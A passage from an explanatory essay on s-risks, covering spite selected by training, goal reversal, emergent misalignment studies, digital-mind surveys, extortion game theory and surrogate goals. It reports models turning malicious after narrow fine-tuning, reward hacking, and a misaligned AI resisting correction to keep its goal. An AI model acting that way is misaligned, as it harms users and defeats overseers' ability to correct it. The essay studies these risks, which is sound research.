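| One firm is fully spiteful, and its rival doesn't know | 6 and 4 | 12 and 8 |
| Both firms are fully spiteful | 6 and 6 | 0 and 0 |
| Both firms are mildly spiteful | 4.5 and 4.5 | 13.5 and 13.5 |

The last row shows where selection can settle if firms can see each other's dispositions and the more profitable dispositions spread. Each firm then treats a unit of its rival's profit as a loss of a third of a unit to itself. Neither firm could earn more by changing its disposition alone, yet both earn less than they would if neither were spiteful.

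This result depends heavily on the rival noticing the spite. If the rival doesn't notice, a fully spiteful firm earns 12 instead of 16, though it still earns more than the rival. The result also depends on the rival backing down. Where aggression provokes more aggression, selection can favour goodwill instead.

DiGiovanni suggests that AI training could select for a preference to harm others in similar ways. Althaus and Baumann share this worry about training many agents together, and recommend environments that reward cooperation. An agent trained to beat its rivals may also be good at gaining power. But the firms in this example only want their rivals to earn less. Such a preference could cause an s-risk only if it extended to the rivals' suffering and outlasted the competition.

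### A humane goal with one mistake in it

An AI designed to reduce suffering has to recognize suffering and give it great weight. If S is the amount of suffering, its goal might be to maximize −S. If a one-character programming error removed the minus sign, the same system would try to cause as much suffering as it could. Reversing the goal of an AI that makes paperclips would only produce one that avoids paperclips. DiGiovanni uses this to explain why a near miss could be worse than a complete failure, which would most likely leave the AI indifferent to suffering.

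A harmless reversal of this kind happened at OpenAI in 2019. Researchers were training a language model to produce text that people rated highly, but a coding error reversed the sign of the reward, so the model learned to produce text that people rated poorly. The same error reversed a penalty that kept the text close to ordinary language, so the model continued to write fluently instead of producing gibberish. Raters had been told to give sexually explicit text very low scores, and the model soon produced only text of that kind. The researchers were asleep during the training run and discovered the problem after it had finished.

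This shows that a reversal can happen, but not that one is likely. Most programming mistakes don't reverse a goal and leave everything else intact. Even in this case, the model stayed fluent only because two signs changed together. A reversed system would tend to behave so badly that ordinary testing would reveal it, if people tested it before it could resist correction.

Other near misses don't require an exact reversal. DiGiovanni describes an AI that cares about sentient minds but misunderstands happiness, and therefore creates as many suffering minds as possible. Such an error could be harder to notice, because the AI might behave well in familiar situations and go wrong only with kinds of minds it was never tested on.

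An AI of either kind would start with whatever power its developers gave it, and it would have a reason to preserve its goal, since changing it would make the original goal harder to achieve. DiGiovanni concludes that a small improvement in alignment, the effort to make an AI's goals match what people intend, could increase this danger, because a system must have a concept of suffering to get that concept slightly wrong.

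### Malicious behaviour in language models

DiGiovanni also suggests that AI models could learn vengefulness by imitating people, and gives Microsoft's Bing chatbot as an early example. Researchers have since found that teaching a model one narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it malicious in general, an effect they call emergent misalignment.

The Center on Long-Term Risk collaborated on the original experiment, which Betley and colleagues published in 2025. They trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws and didn't tell the user. Afterwards, the model sometimes answered unrelated questions by praising Nazis or saying that AI should enslave humans. It gave misaligned answers to selected questions about 20% of the time, while the original model never did. The effect disappeared when the users in the training examples asked for insecure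 code for a computer security class. Since the code was the same in both cases, the effect apparently came from the malice that the deception implied.

The Center later found that examples of reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how a task is scored, can also cause emergent misalignment. One of its case studies produced the effect with training data that contained no misaligned behaviour. The Center also led work on inoculation prompting, a countermeasure in which researchers explicitly ask for the bad behaviour during training and omit that instruction when they use the model. This makes the behaviour less likely to spread to other situations. Anthropic found that the technique also works against misalignment caused by reward hacking.

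These experiments show that ordinary training methods can bring out a malicious character without anyone intending it. They are weaker evidence that a model can acquire the goal of making others suffer. The retrained GPT-4o gave acceptable answers to most of the selected questions, and many of its worst answers were about having power over humans rather than causing them pain. The researchers judged what it wrote and didn't test whether it would give something up to hurt someone.

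The Center has studied whether models become spiteful after reinforcement learning, or training by reward, on constant-sum games, in which one player's gain is always the other's loss. In these games, a player who wants to win and a player who wants the rival to lose make the same moves, so the training rewards both motives equally. A test for spite would need a game where both players could gain, because a spiteful model would then give up some of its own points to hold the other player back. The Center had not published its results by the time it reviewed its work for 2025.

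## Could suffering on this scale arise when nobody wants it?

Slavery and factory farming have caused enormous suffering as a by-product, and future agents could do the same on a larger scale. They could also cause suffering by carrying out a threat after the target refuses to give in, even though both sides would rather have avoided that outcome. The incentive asymmetry doesn't rule out either possibility.

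### What it costs to avoid harm

An agent who would prefer others not to suffer may still make them suffer if the alternative is expensive. In a simple model, the agent avoids causing suffering only if

concern × harm > cost of avoidance.

Harm is the amount of suffering, and concern is how much the agent would give up to prevent one unit of it. Suppose a factory owner would pay 1 cent to spare a digital worker an hour of misery, but a worker who doesn't suffer costs 5 cents an hour more to run. The owner will choose the worker who suffers, despite preferring one who doesn't at the same price.

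With a billion workers, harm and cost both grow a billionfold, so the owner makes the same choice. The size of an s-risk therefore gives a mildly concerned agent no extra reason to avoid it when the costs of doing so recur for every mind. Large scale does make one-off costs easier to justify. If 10 million euros of research could produce a contented worker who costs nothing extra to run, the same owner would pay for the research as long as more than a billion hours of misery were at stake.

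An owner's decision depends on how likely they think it is that the workers can suffer, as well as on how much they care. An owner who puts the chance at only 1% will, in expectation, count only 1% of the harm, and may refuse to pay even a twentieth of a cent to prevent it.

DiGiovanni describes how a spacefaring civilization might cause astronomical suffering as a side effect of digital labour, detailed simulations or the spread of wildlife. To avoid that suffering, the civilization would have to give up something different in each case.

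Whether digital labour would involve unwanted suffering depends mainly on how much designers would have to sacrifice to prevent it. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), a paper on how to assess AI consciousness, uses four conditions that the philosopher Thomas Metzinger considers necessary for suffering to show that consciousness alone isn't enough. Besides being conscious, a system must have a model of itself that makes its states feel like its own, some of those states must feel bad, and the system must experience them as real rather than recognize them as representations. If Metzinger is right, designers could prevent suffering by leaving out any one of these features. They would sacrifice little if the mind worked just as well without it, but a lot if, for example, bad feelings turned out to be the most efficient way to learn from mistakes.

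Preventing suffering in a simulation can make the simulation less accurate. A civilization might simulate the evolution of life on many planets in great detail to predict how unknown alien societies behave and avoid harmful encounters with them. If the simulated animals can feel, countless generations of them would go hungry and be eaten. Removing predators and disease would change which species evolve, so the simulation would no longer be useful for predicting how real aliens behave. The civilization could use a coarser model instead, just as people forecast the size of a fish population without modelling each fish's nervous system. Simulations are therefore a serious source of suffering only if coarse models aren't good enough and the detailed ones contain minds that can suffer, and nobody knows whether either is true.

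Wildlife is the hardest case, because preventing the animals' suffering may conflict with the reason for spreading them. Someone who spreads wild animals to other planets out of a love of untouched nature would not want to manage those planets for the animals' comfort, even if doing so took no effort or resources. DiGiovanni thinks that future agents may have little reason to create biological life, but that people who value nature this way wouldn't accept digital minds as a substitute.

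DiGiovanni also considers why people today do so little about the suffering of wild animals. They may not care, they may care more about other things, or they may fear that intervening would make matters worse. Better forecasting would reduce that fear. Technology might also lead people to care more, if they tend to discount suffering because they can't prevent it. But neither change would affect people who simply want nature left alone.

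### How many digital minds, and how happy?

Digital labour and simulations could cause suffering on an astronomical scale only if computers can have experiences. *Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) surveyed 67 specialists about digital minds, defined as computer systems capable of subjective experience. The survey counted only systems whose capacity for welfare, meaning how much they can benefit or be harmed, is at least roughly that of a typical human. The median estimates were a 90% probability that such minds are possible in principle and a 73% probability that someone will eventually create one. The median probability of one being created was 20% by 2030, 50% by 2050 and 65% by 2100.

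Caviola and Saad then asked how fast the total welfare capacity of digital minds would grow if the first one were a machine-learning system created by 2040. The median answers were 5 years to match the capacity of a billion humans and 10 years to match that of a trillion. Respondents disagreed widely. Even without those who answered "never", the average was 89 years for a billion and almost 500 for a trillion.

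The fast forecasts rest partly on how easily software can be copied. Training a model takes far more computing power than running it, so whoever trains the first digital mind could run thousands or millions of copies soon afterwards. A common assumption is that a digital mind would need about as much computation as a human brain, which is put at 10¹⁵ operations per second. A trillion digital minds would then need 10²⁷ operations per second, and some respondents thought that much effective computing power might exist by the time the first one arrives. Mogensen, Saad and Butlin note that electronic circuits are much faster than neurons, so a digital mind might have many lifetimes of experience in a few hours.

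These specialists probably take digital minds more seriously than most experts do, since Caviola and Saad recruited many of them from research groups that study the subject. *The Sentience Readiness Index* (2026) cites a broader survey of 582 AI researchers and 838 members of the US public. Their median estimates of the chance that AI will have subjective experience by 2034 were between 25% and 30%.

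Others are far more sceptical. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of the views of 272 experts, one participant considered current designs "very probably welfare-irrelevant". Another thought that "in the 0.0001% case" that people develop systems capable of suffering, this could immediately cause many orders of magnitude more suffering than all factory farming so far. Someone who holds that view can't dismiss the expected suffering, even though they put the chance at one in a million.

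Caviola and Saad found no consensus on whether digital minds would be happy. They asked people to rate the minds' combined welfare ten years after the first digital mind, on a scale from 1 (strongly negative) to 7 (strongly positive). The median answer was 5, slightly better than neutral, and 20% of those who answered expected welfare to be negative.

Welfare could be positive on balance even if there were vast suffering. If digital minds had the welfare capacity of a trillion humans, and 99% of them lived well while 1% were miserable, the total could be strongly positive. But the miserable 1% would have the welfare capacity of 10 billion people, more than are alive today. Even this might not be an s-risk on Daniel's definition, because it would have to exceed all past suffering, including that of wild animals over hundreds of millions of years. To do so, it would have to last a long time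 or spread far beyond Earth. The survey covers only ten years, so it gives some idea of how quickly the numbers could grow but little idea of how the minds would fare once civilization had settled other star systems.

### Will avoidance be cheap?

Caviola and Saad's respondents gave several reasons to expect good lives for digital minds. Developers could design them to be happy. Training could link success at a task with pleasure, so that minds enjoy their work by default. The minds might be able to modify themselves to remove bad experiences. Contented workers might also be more productive and reliable, and companions with pleasant inner lives might sell better. In that case, preventing suffering would be profitable, and even an owner indifferent to the minds' welfare would choose the happy design.

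Other respondents doubted that usefulness and happiness go together so reliably. A developer who selects for obedience and performance may get minds that have both but are unhappy. Many may have monotonous work and no power to change their situation. Training could also be unpleasant, especially if it relies on punishment. The median respondent expected only 10% of digital minds' welfare to occur before release, but some thought that intense suffering in training might outweigh everything that came later.

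The analogy with human workers is also imperfect. A miserable employee can quit, complain or work slowly, which gives the employer a reason to care. The owner of a digital mind could remove those behaviours without removing the misery. Happy minds are better for business only if misery leads to behaviour that costs the owner money.

Owners may also not know that there is any suffering to avoid. Caviola and Saad asked respondents what share of digital minds humans would create intentionally. The answers clustered near zero, half and 100%, with a median of 37%. Most respondents also expected only a small minority of digital minds to have jobs that involve talking to people, so few members of the public would meet the rest. They expected the public to greatly underestimate how much digital minds can benefit or suffer.

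*AI Consciousness and Public Perceptions* (Fernandez, Kyosovska et al., 2024) compares four futures, which differ in whether advanced AI is conscious and whether society believes it is. The worst, according to the paper, is the one in which AI is conscious but society believes it isn't, because people could then cause suffering on an unprecedented scale without recognizing it. The paper recommends that nobody try to build conscious AI, and that researchers look for better ways to detect consciousness. If most digital minds come about by accident, ending deliberate attempts to build them would prevent only a minority, so more depends on better detection.

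A mistaken belief is easier to correct than indifference, at least in principle. A reliable test for suffering might be enough to persuade owners who already care a little to make their digital minds comfortable, if doing so takes few resources. The test wouldn't change what owners do if they don't care at all, unless somebody else made them act on it.

### Paying others to prevent suffering

The philosopher Toby Ord calls an exchange moral trade when at least one side is trying to make the world better by its own standards. For example, someone who cares about litter might agree to start recycling if a neighbour who cares about recycling stops littering. Another example is the deal MacAskill and Moorhouse envisage in their essay for Forethought, in which a caring minority pays for digital minds to be treated decently.

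Whether the owner cares then matters less, because the minority does care and can pay for decent treatment. If decent treatment for every digital mind costs 0.1% of a civilization's resources, a minority that owns 1% of those resources could cover the whole cost with a tenth of its wealth. If it costs 5%, the same minority could spend everything it has and still protect only a fifth of the minds.

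MacAskill and Moorhouse think advanced technology could make such deals much easier. AI advisers could search for mutually beneficial trades and draw up contracts that nobody can break. But the minority has to own something that others want. If one person or a small group holds all the power, they may not care about digital minds, and anyone who does may have nothing to offer them.

Trade also works best when the two sides want different things. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that two people who want different gods worshipped may have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist. This makes trade over wildlife difficult. An indifferent factory owner will readily accept payment to replace miserable workers with happy ones, but someone who wants wilderness on a thousand planets, with its predators and parasites, cares about the very things that people trying to reduce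 suffering want to change.

Paying to end suffering can also lead to more of it. MacAskill and Moorhouse mention that someone can buy a caged bird and set it free. But if people do this regularly, trappers have a reason to catch more birds. Similarly, an owner of digital minds who learns that a rich minority will pay to end their suffering could create more suffering minds, or threaten to.

### Why carry out a threat?

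In *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, Baumann considers threats an important source of agential s-risks. Suppose Alice threatens to create a great many suffering minds unless Bob gives her 10 units of his resources. Bob cares about such minds, but Alice doesn't. Creating them would use 1 unit of her own resources.

If both are rational and know everything relevant about each other, no minds should suffer. Once Bob has refused, Alice would lose 1 unit by carrying out the threat and gain nothing. Unless she has bound herself in advance, Bob can expect her to drop it, so he has no reason to give in. If she can bind herself, for instance by building a machine that acts automatically, the outcome depends on whether Bob gives in to such threats. If he does, the machine does nothing. If he never does, and Alice knows this, she would only lose 1 unit by making the threat, so she doesn't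 make it.

War poses the same puzzle. In *Rationalist explanations for war*, Fearon (1995) asks why rational states ever fight, since both would be better off agreeing to the likely result and avoiding the destruction. Suppose two states dispute a territory worth 100, each has an even chance of winning a war, and the war would destroy a fifth of the value. Each can expect 0.5 × 80 = 40 from fighting, so both would do better with any peaceful division that gives each more than 40. Fearon argues that explaining a war requires explaining both why a state might gain from it and why the two sides can't find such a deal.

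Fearon accepts two main explanations and a third that he finds less convincing. The first is that each side has private information about its strength or resolve and a reason to misrepresent it. The second is that one side can't credibly promise to keep the agreement. The third is that the disputed object may be impossible to divide. All three can also lead a side to carry out a threat.

### If Alice doesn't know who will refuse

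Suppose a share q of potential targets never give in, and Alice can't tell them from the others. As before, she gains 10 from each target who concedes and pays 1 to carry out each threat that fails. She has bound herself to do so, perhaps because nobody would take her later threats seriously if she didn't. Her average gain per threat is

10 × (1 − q) − 1 × q = 10 − 11q,

which is positive whenever q is below 10/11, or about 91%. If half of all targets refuse, she gains 4.5 on average by threatening everyone. Half of her threats then end in suffering that neither she nor her targets wanted.

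| Share of targets who never give in | Can Alice recognize them? | Alice's average gain if she threatens everyone | Threats she makes per 100 targets | Threats she carries out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | 10 | 100 | 0 |
| 50% | No | 4.5 | 100 | 50 |
| 90% | No | 0.1 | 100 | 90 |
| 95% | No | −0.45 | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | Yes | 4.5 | 50 | 0 |
| 100% | Yes | −1 | 0 | 0 |

A policy of never giving in can thus make matters worse at first. As the share of targets who refuse rises from 50% to 90%, Alice carries out more threats. Threats stop only once refusal is so common that threatening no longer benefits her, or once she can see who will refuse. If everyone refuses and she knows it, she makes no threats.

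If a threatener gains G when the target concedes and loses k when it carries out the threat, it can expect to benefit from threatening as long as the probability q that the target refuses is below G/(G + k). When G is 1,000 and k is 1, that threshold is 99.9%. So threats are hardest to deter when there is a lot to extort and producing suffering takes few resources.

The amount of suffering doesn't appear in this formula. The threatened suffering has to be large enough to persuade some targets to give in, but beyond that, Alice has no reason to limit it unless more suffering would leave her worse off. Her gain of 10 could come from a threat to harm a thousand minds or a trillion.

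Whether Bob is wise to adopt a policy of refusing threats depends on whether others can see that policy. Suppose he would lose 10 by giving in, and an executed threat would be as bad for him as losing 100. If he always gives in, he loses 10. If he always refuses, and Alice recognizes this with probability r, he faces the threat only when she fails to recognize it, so his expected loss is 100 × (1 − r). Refusing is better for him only if r is above 90%.

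Alice can also choose how much to demand. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, describes the trade-off that uncertainty creates for states at the bargaining table: a more generous offer is more likely to avert war but leaves less for the state that makes it. The best offer therefore usually carries some risk of rejection. Alice's position is similar. Suppose the most that different targets would pay is spread evenly between 0 and 20. If she demands x, a share x/20 of them refuse, and her average gain is

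x × (1 − x/20) − x/20.

This is highest at x = 9.5, when 47.5% of targets refuse. Alice could carry out fewer threats by asking for less, but the suffering doesn't matter to her, so she accepts this refusal rate.

Bob might try to avoid the threat by announcing that he will never pay, but Alice would learn little from this, because targets who would pay have the same reason to say it. If instead every target who would refuse could prove it, they would all have a reason to do so, and Alice could infer that anyone without proof would give in. She would then threaten only those without proof, and no threat would end in suffering. These threats would still transfer resources from people who care about suffering to people who don't.

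### If promises aren't credible

A commitment problem arises when both sides want an agreement but at least one would later have a reason to break it. In extortion, for example, if Bob pays Alice 10 today, she can make the same threat tomorrow. Unless she can credibly promise to leave him alone, he gains very little by paying, so he may refuse even though he would have been willing to pay once to end the matter.

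Powell argues that large, rapid shifts in power cause many wars. Suppose two states have a combined income of 100 this year and 100 next year. A war would destroy a fifth of whatever income remains, and the winner would take the rest. The first state has a 70% chance of winning a war this year but only a 10% chance next year. If it attacks now, it can expect 0.7 × 160 = 112. If it waits, it can expect at most 108, which is all 100 of this year's income, if the rival hands it over, plus the 0.1 × 80 = 8 it could expect from a war next year. So it attacks, which leaves the rival with an expected 0.3 × 160 = 48. Both states would do better with a peaceful split of 120 to 80, but the rival can't commit to paying the extra 20 next year, when it will be the stronger side. AI systems whose abilities grow quickly could face the same problem with one another or with humans.

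Fearon's third explanation is that two rivals may fight over something they can't easily share, such as a throne or a holy site. He doubts that this explains many wars, because the sides can usually compensate the loser, take turns or draw lots. Powell argues that these disputes are really commitment problems. Suppose the site is worth 100 and fighting would give each side an expected 40, as in the territorial dispute. A coin toss gives each an expected 50, so both prefer it to war. But the loser of the toss has nothing and could still expect 40 from fighting. The coin toss brings peace only if both sides can bind themselves to accept the result.

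### What capable agents could avoid by themselves

More capable agents might be able to solve these problems. In *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?*, Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022) examine when artificial general intelligences (AGIs), AI systems with broad abilities at or above the human level, could come into conflict. In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, the part of the series on causes, Clifton describes how AGIs could be open and trustworthy in ways that humans can't. Two AGIs could let each other inspect copies of themselves, and the copies could report back only what the two need to know to reach a deal, so neither has to reveal its weaknesses. They could also build a successor together whose goal is to carry out their treaty.

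If both sides have these abilities, private information and broken promises should rarely lead to conflict. But Clifton gives three reasons why they may not have them in time. Early AGIs might be able to start a destructive conflict before they can redesign themselves or understand one another. Becoming more transparent might take time that they need to keep up with a rival. And some facts may be too complicated to prove. To find out how willing a vast civilization is to fight, others might have to run simulations that take a lot of computing power, showing what it would do in many situations.

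Progress towards perfect openness and credibility could also increase the danger at first. An agent that gets better at binding itself can make more convincing threats, so it may make more of them before its targets get better at proving that they will refuse.

Even with perfect credibility, agents could still end up in conflict because each may make a binding commitment before learning what the other has committed to. Suppose two agents have to divide 100 units and each can demand either 40 or 60. If both demand 40, they split the remaining 20 and get 50 each. If one demands 60 and the other 40, both get what they asked for. If both demand 60, they fight and get nothing. An agent who thinks the other will demand 60 with probability r expects 60 × (1 − r) from demanding 60, and 40r + 50 × (1 − r) from demanding 40. The higher demand is better if r is below 20%. Two agents who each think the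 other is more than 80% likely to demand 40 will therefore both demand 60 and get nothing.

Clifton suggests ways to reduce this danger. For example, agents could commit in advance to a second round of bargaining in case their first commitments clash. But the agents might also disagree over the rules for the second round.

Capability doesn't help prevent conflict if one of the agents doesn't mind it. Besides the spiteful agents from the previous section, Clifton mentions unforgiving ones, who would rather punish an opponent forever than accept a settlement they dislike. Clifton thinks extreme forms of either preference are unlikely. But even mild forms leave fewer deals that both sides prefer to fighting, which makes every other cause of conflict more dangerous.

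So the optimistic case is stronger for mature agents who have had time to learn about each other than for the first generation of powerful AIs, whose early commitments might bind everyone who comes later.

### Who is open to such threats?

Threatening to cause suffering works only on someone who cares about suffering. An AI that wants only paperclips would not give up a single one to save a trillion minds from torture, so an enemy would do better to threaten its factories. This is an important objection to the idea that conflicts between powerful AIs would lead to s-risks. If most AIs are indifferent to suffering, as the argument from random goals suggests, they have no reason to pressure one another by causing it or threatening to. Their wars might still destroy a great deal, and might cause suffering as a side effect.

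The objection has limits. An agent indifferent to everyone else's suffering may still fear its own, if it can suffer. The paperclip AI could also threaten people, or an AI that shares their values. This kind of threat requires a target who cares about suffering and has something worth extorting, and a threatener who doesn't care enough about suffering to hold back.

A future with mixed values is therefore the most exposed to threats. If a share f of agents care about suffering and agents meet in random pairs, a share 2f(1 − f) of the pairs contain one who cares and one who doesn't. That share is 0% if nobody cares or everybody does, and 50% if half of them do. Moral trade also needs this mixture, since it involves a caring minority paying indifferent owners. As more agents care about suffering, side-effect suffering becomes less likely, but the danger from threats can grow at first.

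Baumann's proposal to deflect threats relies on the fact that a threat works only if the target cares about the outcome. An agent could adopt an additional, harmless goal, called a surrogate goal, and take threats against it just as seriously as threats against what it really values. If Bob's AI reacts to a threat to simulate clouds as it would to a threat to simulate suffering minds, Alice can threaten clouds and gain just as much. In the example where half of all targets refuse, she would still carry out half of her threats, but doing so would only create simulated clouds.

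*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) tests four ways to give language models a surrogate goal. Fine-tuning (further training on examples) worked about as well as a method that takes the model through three steps when it receives a threat. Both made the model respond to threats against the surrogate goal much as it responds to ordinary threats. The paper also tests threats that concern neither the original goal nor the surrogate, because a model that started giving in to those too would be easier to exploit.

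For this to prevent suffering, Alice also has to choose the surrogate as her target. She has no reason to prefer it if both threats work equally well and take the same effort, so designers would have to make the harmless threat slightly easier or more effective. If they made it much more effective, they would encourage extortion.

### How much do executed threats matter?

In *Is most expected suffering due to worst-case outcomes?*, Baumann says that large-scale threats are very unlikely to materialize, while MacAskill and Moorhouse warn about the value that executed threats could destroy. Both could be right, because an improbable threat could still do great damage if carried out.

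Suppose there is a 1% chance that agents will use 10% of all future resources to carry out threats, and that everyone otherwise uses their resources well. If resources used for threats do as much harm as the same amount does good elsewhere, the risk reduces the future's expected value by only 0.2%. If they do 100 times as much harm, the reduction is about 10%, and if they do 1,000 times as much, it is about 100%. If the chance were one in a million instead of 1%, even 1,000 times as much harm would reduce expected value by only 0.01%. A "very unlikely" risk can therefore remove almost none of the future's expected value or roughly all of it.

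MacAskill and Moorhouse give several reasons why the harm might weigh so heavily. Some moral views give suffering much more weight than happiness. Some terrible things may take fewer resources to produce than anything good enough to make up for them. On some views, there is a limit to how good a future can be but no comparable limit to how bad it can be, so every executed threat makes the future worse even after more good things have stopped making it better.

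Threats can also do damage even if nobody carries them out. People who care about suffering may be less willing to make threats than others, and if they keep giving in, they could lose most of their resources to extortion, leaving them less for moral trade. MacAskill and Moorhouse mention a legal system that reliably prevents threats, but they doubt that all sides would agree to one or that it would last. People who profit from extortion have a reason to oppose it.

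Executed threats could account for more expected suffering than suffering caused as a side effect, even if they are much rarer, but nobody knows how much rarer or how much worse they would be. Baumann gives no percentage for large-scale threats, and MacAskill and Moorhouse say they haven't studied the issue closely. They add that public research on threats is scarce partly because researchers hesitate to publish it, since learning about the subject can make threats more likely.

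## How low can the probability of an s-risk be put?

Hardly anyone who writes about s-risks gives a percentage for their probability. Most published judgements only compare their likelihood with that of human extinction, and these comparisons seem to conflict. 80,000 Hours and DiGiovanni think extinction is much more likely, while Daniel thinks s-risks are not much less likely than extinction caused by AI.

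All three judgements could be right, because they cover different outcomes. The 80,000 Hours profile is about outcomes worse than extinction, DiGiovanni's comparison covers only the worst s-risks, and Daniel's covers s-risks of every kind. For example, all three would hold if AI had a 5% chance of causing extinction, while the chance was 2% for any s-risk, 0.1% for an outcome worse than extinction and 0.01% for one of the worst s-risks.

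Daniel's main reason is that s-risks require only technologies that people worried about AI already expect. Superintelligent AI would provide the means, and artificial minds that can suffer would be the victims. Extinction doesn't require such minds. But if digital minds have a 73% chance of ever existing, as the median specialist in Caviola and Saad's survey thought, this extra requirement lowers the probability of an s-risk by only about a quarter. The minds would also have to suffer in astronomical numbers, however, and the survey doesn't estimate how likely that is.

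In *Why are we so complacent about AI hell?*, Drescher guesses that the probability of an s-risk is 0.1–10%. Drescher starts with a 90% chance that several powerful AIs emerge at about the same time, instead of one pulling far ahead, and estimates that s-risks are perhaps 1–10% as likely as that, because one failure of coordination could start a war. Multiplying the two gives 0.9–9%, which Drescher then widens. Most of the uncertainty is in the second estimate, since a war between AIs would be an s-risk only if it made vast numbers of minds suffer.

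*Database of existential risk estimates* (Aird, 2020) collects every estimate Aird could find of the chance of extinction or a similarly extreme outcome. The entries closest to s-risks don't estimate the probability of an s-risk. Tomasik gave a 72% chance that space colonization inspired by humans, if it happens, will cause more suffering than it prevents, but this estimate doesn't cover how much more. The economist Bryan Caplan gave a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within a thousand years and last for at least a thousand. Such a government might or might not cause an s-risk.

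Two surveys from 2026 offer a comparison. A February survey asked leading figures in AI safety and existential risk about extinction or permanent human disempowerment, and 59 agreed to share their answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) asked AI experts about an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years.

| Source | Outcome | Judgement |
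|---|---|---|
| 80,000 Hours | Worse than human extinction | Very low, much lower than extinction |
| DiGiovanni | The worst s-risks | Much less likely than extinction |
| Daniel | Severe suffering vastly exceeding all on Earth so far | Not much less likely than extinction from AI |
| Drescher | An s-risk by shortly after superintelligence arrives | 0.1–10% |
| February 2026 survey | Extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100 | Median 25%, range 5–95% |
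| Forecasting Research Institute | AI catastrophe killing over 10% of people by 2100 | Median 2% if AI progress is slow, 10% if it is rapid |

An outcome "much less likely" than these figures need not have a tiny probability. One a hundred times less likely than the February survey's median of 25% would still have a 1 in 400 chance. But the 25% covers more than extinction, which one respondent put below 10%. It also overlaps with s-risks, because some futures in which humans lose power would contain astronomical suffering, though other s-risks could happen with humans fully in charge.

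### What the estimates rest on

Nobody has data on past human extinctions or s-risks, so these figures are mostly informed guesses. Aird warns that such estimates often took little time, that it can be hard to tell what they refer to, and that people who study existential risks are probably more pessimistic than average. Aird also notes in the database that many of them had seen one another's numbers, so agreement between them is weak evidence. One survey that people were still citing twelve years later reportedly had only 13 participants.

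Small changes to a question can change the estimate a lot. Caplan's 5% falls to 0.1% if the number of independent countries doesn't decrease, and rises to 25% if only one country remains. The experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey gave a 0.08% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 if progress is slow and 1% if it is rapid.

Bias could distort estimates of the probability of s-risks in either direction. Most estimates come from people who already think the subject is important, and they may put the probability too high. But Daniel points out that people judge how likely something is partly by how easily they can recall an example, which leads them to underestimate the probability of unprecedented events.

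Critics disagree about what to do with such numbers. AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that governments shouldn't use them. The review *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood* finds no single best way to quantify existential risks, but recommends structured methods such as the Delphi technique, in which experts revise their answers over several rounds. It also criticises researchers for still citing figures from poorly conducted exercises when sounder ones exist. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) accepts that expert judgement may be the best evidence available, but recommends additional tools that don't require a probability.

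These criticisms don't show that the true probability is low. If an estimate of 1% is unreliable, that is a reason to ignore it, but no reason to think the probability is one in a billion.

### Why one in a billion is hard to defend

Even so, people often want to give a much lower probability. The blog Slate Star Codex describes a calculator in which users chose the probability that dangerous superintelligences would exist within a century. The lowest option was 0.01%, and some objected that they couldn't choose one in a million or one in a billion.

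Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain why such low figures need unusually strong support. An argument that a catastrophe has a one-in-a-billion chance gives only the chance if the argument is sound. Let X be the catastrophe and A the claim that the argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

Suppose an argument puts the probability of a catastrophe at 10⁻¹², but there is a 1% chance that the argument is unsound, in which case the probability would be 10⁻⁴. The possibility of error adds 0.01 × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁶, so the total is about one in a million, which is a million times the argument's figure. Even an argument that the catastrophe is impossible would leave the total at one in a million if it had the same chance of being unsound.

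Flawed arguments are common. Ord and colleagues cite a study which estimated that journals would retract 0.1% to 1% of biomedical papers if they all received as much scrutiny as the best ones. More papers than that have serious flaws, because not every flawed paper is retracted. Simple calculations also go wrong, even when lives depend on them. About 1–2% of drug doses given in hospitals are incorrect.

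Ord and colleagues argue that this kind of uncertainty is more likely to raise an extremely low probability than to lower it, because practically any other figure would be higher. The correction hardly matters for moderate risks, where it might change 10% to 10.001%.

The result depends heavily on P(X | not A), which is usually even harder to estimate than the chance of error. In a lottery with 100 million tickets, the draw might be rigged, so the usual argument about a particular ticket's chance of winning could be unsound. But if we don't know whom the fraud would favour, that chance is still about 1 in 100 million. A tiny probability is easy to defend for one specific possibility among many similar ones.

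Daniel's talk opens with an episode of *Black Mirror* in which a man breaks the will of an uploaded mind by making her experience months of solitary confinement in a few seconds. Daniel considers it virtually certain that this exact story will never come true. But an s-risk could happen in many different ways, so we can't judge its probability from a single scenario.

### Errors in the incentive argument

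Ord and colleagues divide an argument into its theory, its model and its calculations, any of which can be wrong. The incentive argument for the rarity of s-risks involves little calculation, so its theory and model matter most. The theory is that powerful agents' aims largely determine what happens. The model is that hardly any of these agents will want suffering, that the others can avoid causing it without giving up much, and that they will rarely carry out threats.

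Suppose the theory has a 90% chance of being adequate and the model has an 80% chance if the theory is. The argument is then sound with a probability of 0.9 × 0.8 = 72%. Suppose also that the chance of an s-risk is one in a trillion if the argument is sound and 1 in 1,000 if it isn't. The overall chance is

0.72 × 10⁻¹² + 0.28 × 10⁻³ ≈ 1 in 3,600.

Suppose the chance of an s-risk is 1 in 1,000 if the argument that s-risks are rare is unsound. To put the overall probability at one in a million, we would then have to be at least 99.9% sure that the argument is sound. It is hard to be that sure when competition could override agents' aims, comfortable digital minds could require a lot of resources, and agents could gain from extortion.

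A second argument helps if it would fail for different reasons. We have never observed an s-risk, which might provide such an argument, although Laplace's rule alone doesn't give a very low probability. If each argument had a 20% chance of being unsound, and their errors were independent, both would fail 4% of the time. But the errors might not be independent, because a new technology for creating minds could make history a poor guide and also create victims whose suffering nobody notices. If the second argument failed half the time when the first did, both would fail 10% of the time.

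Someone can still defend a very low total probability by denying that the chance of an s-risk would be as high as 1 in 1,000 if the incentive argument failed. But they would need another argument for the lower figure, and that argument could also be unsound.

### Discounting large claims

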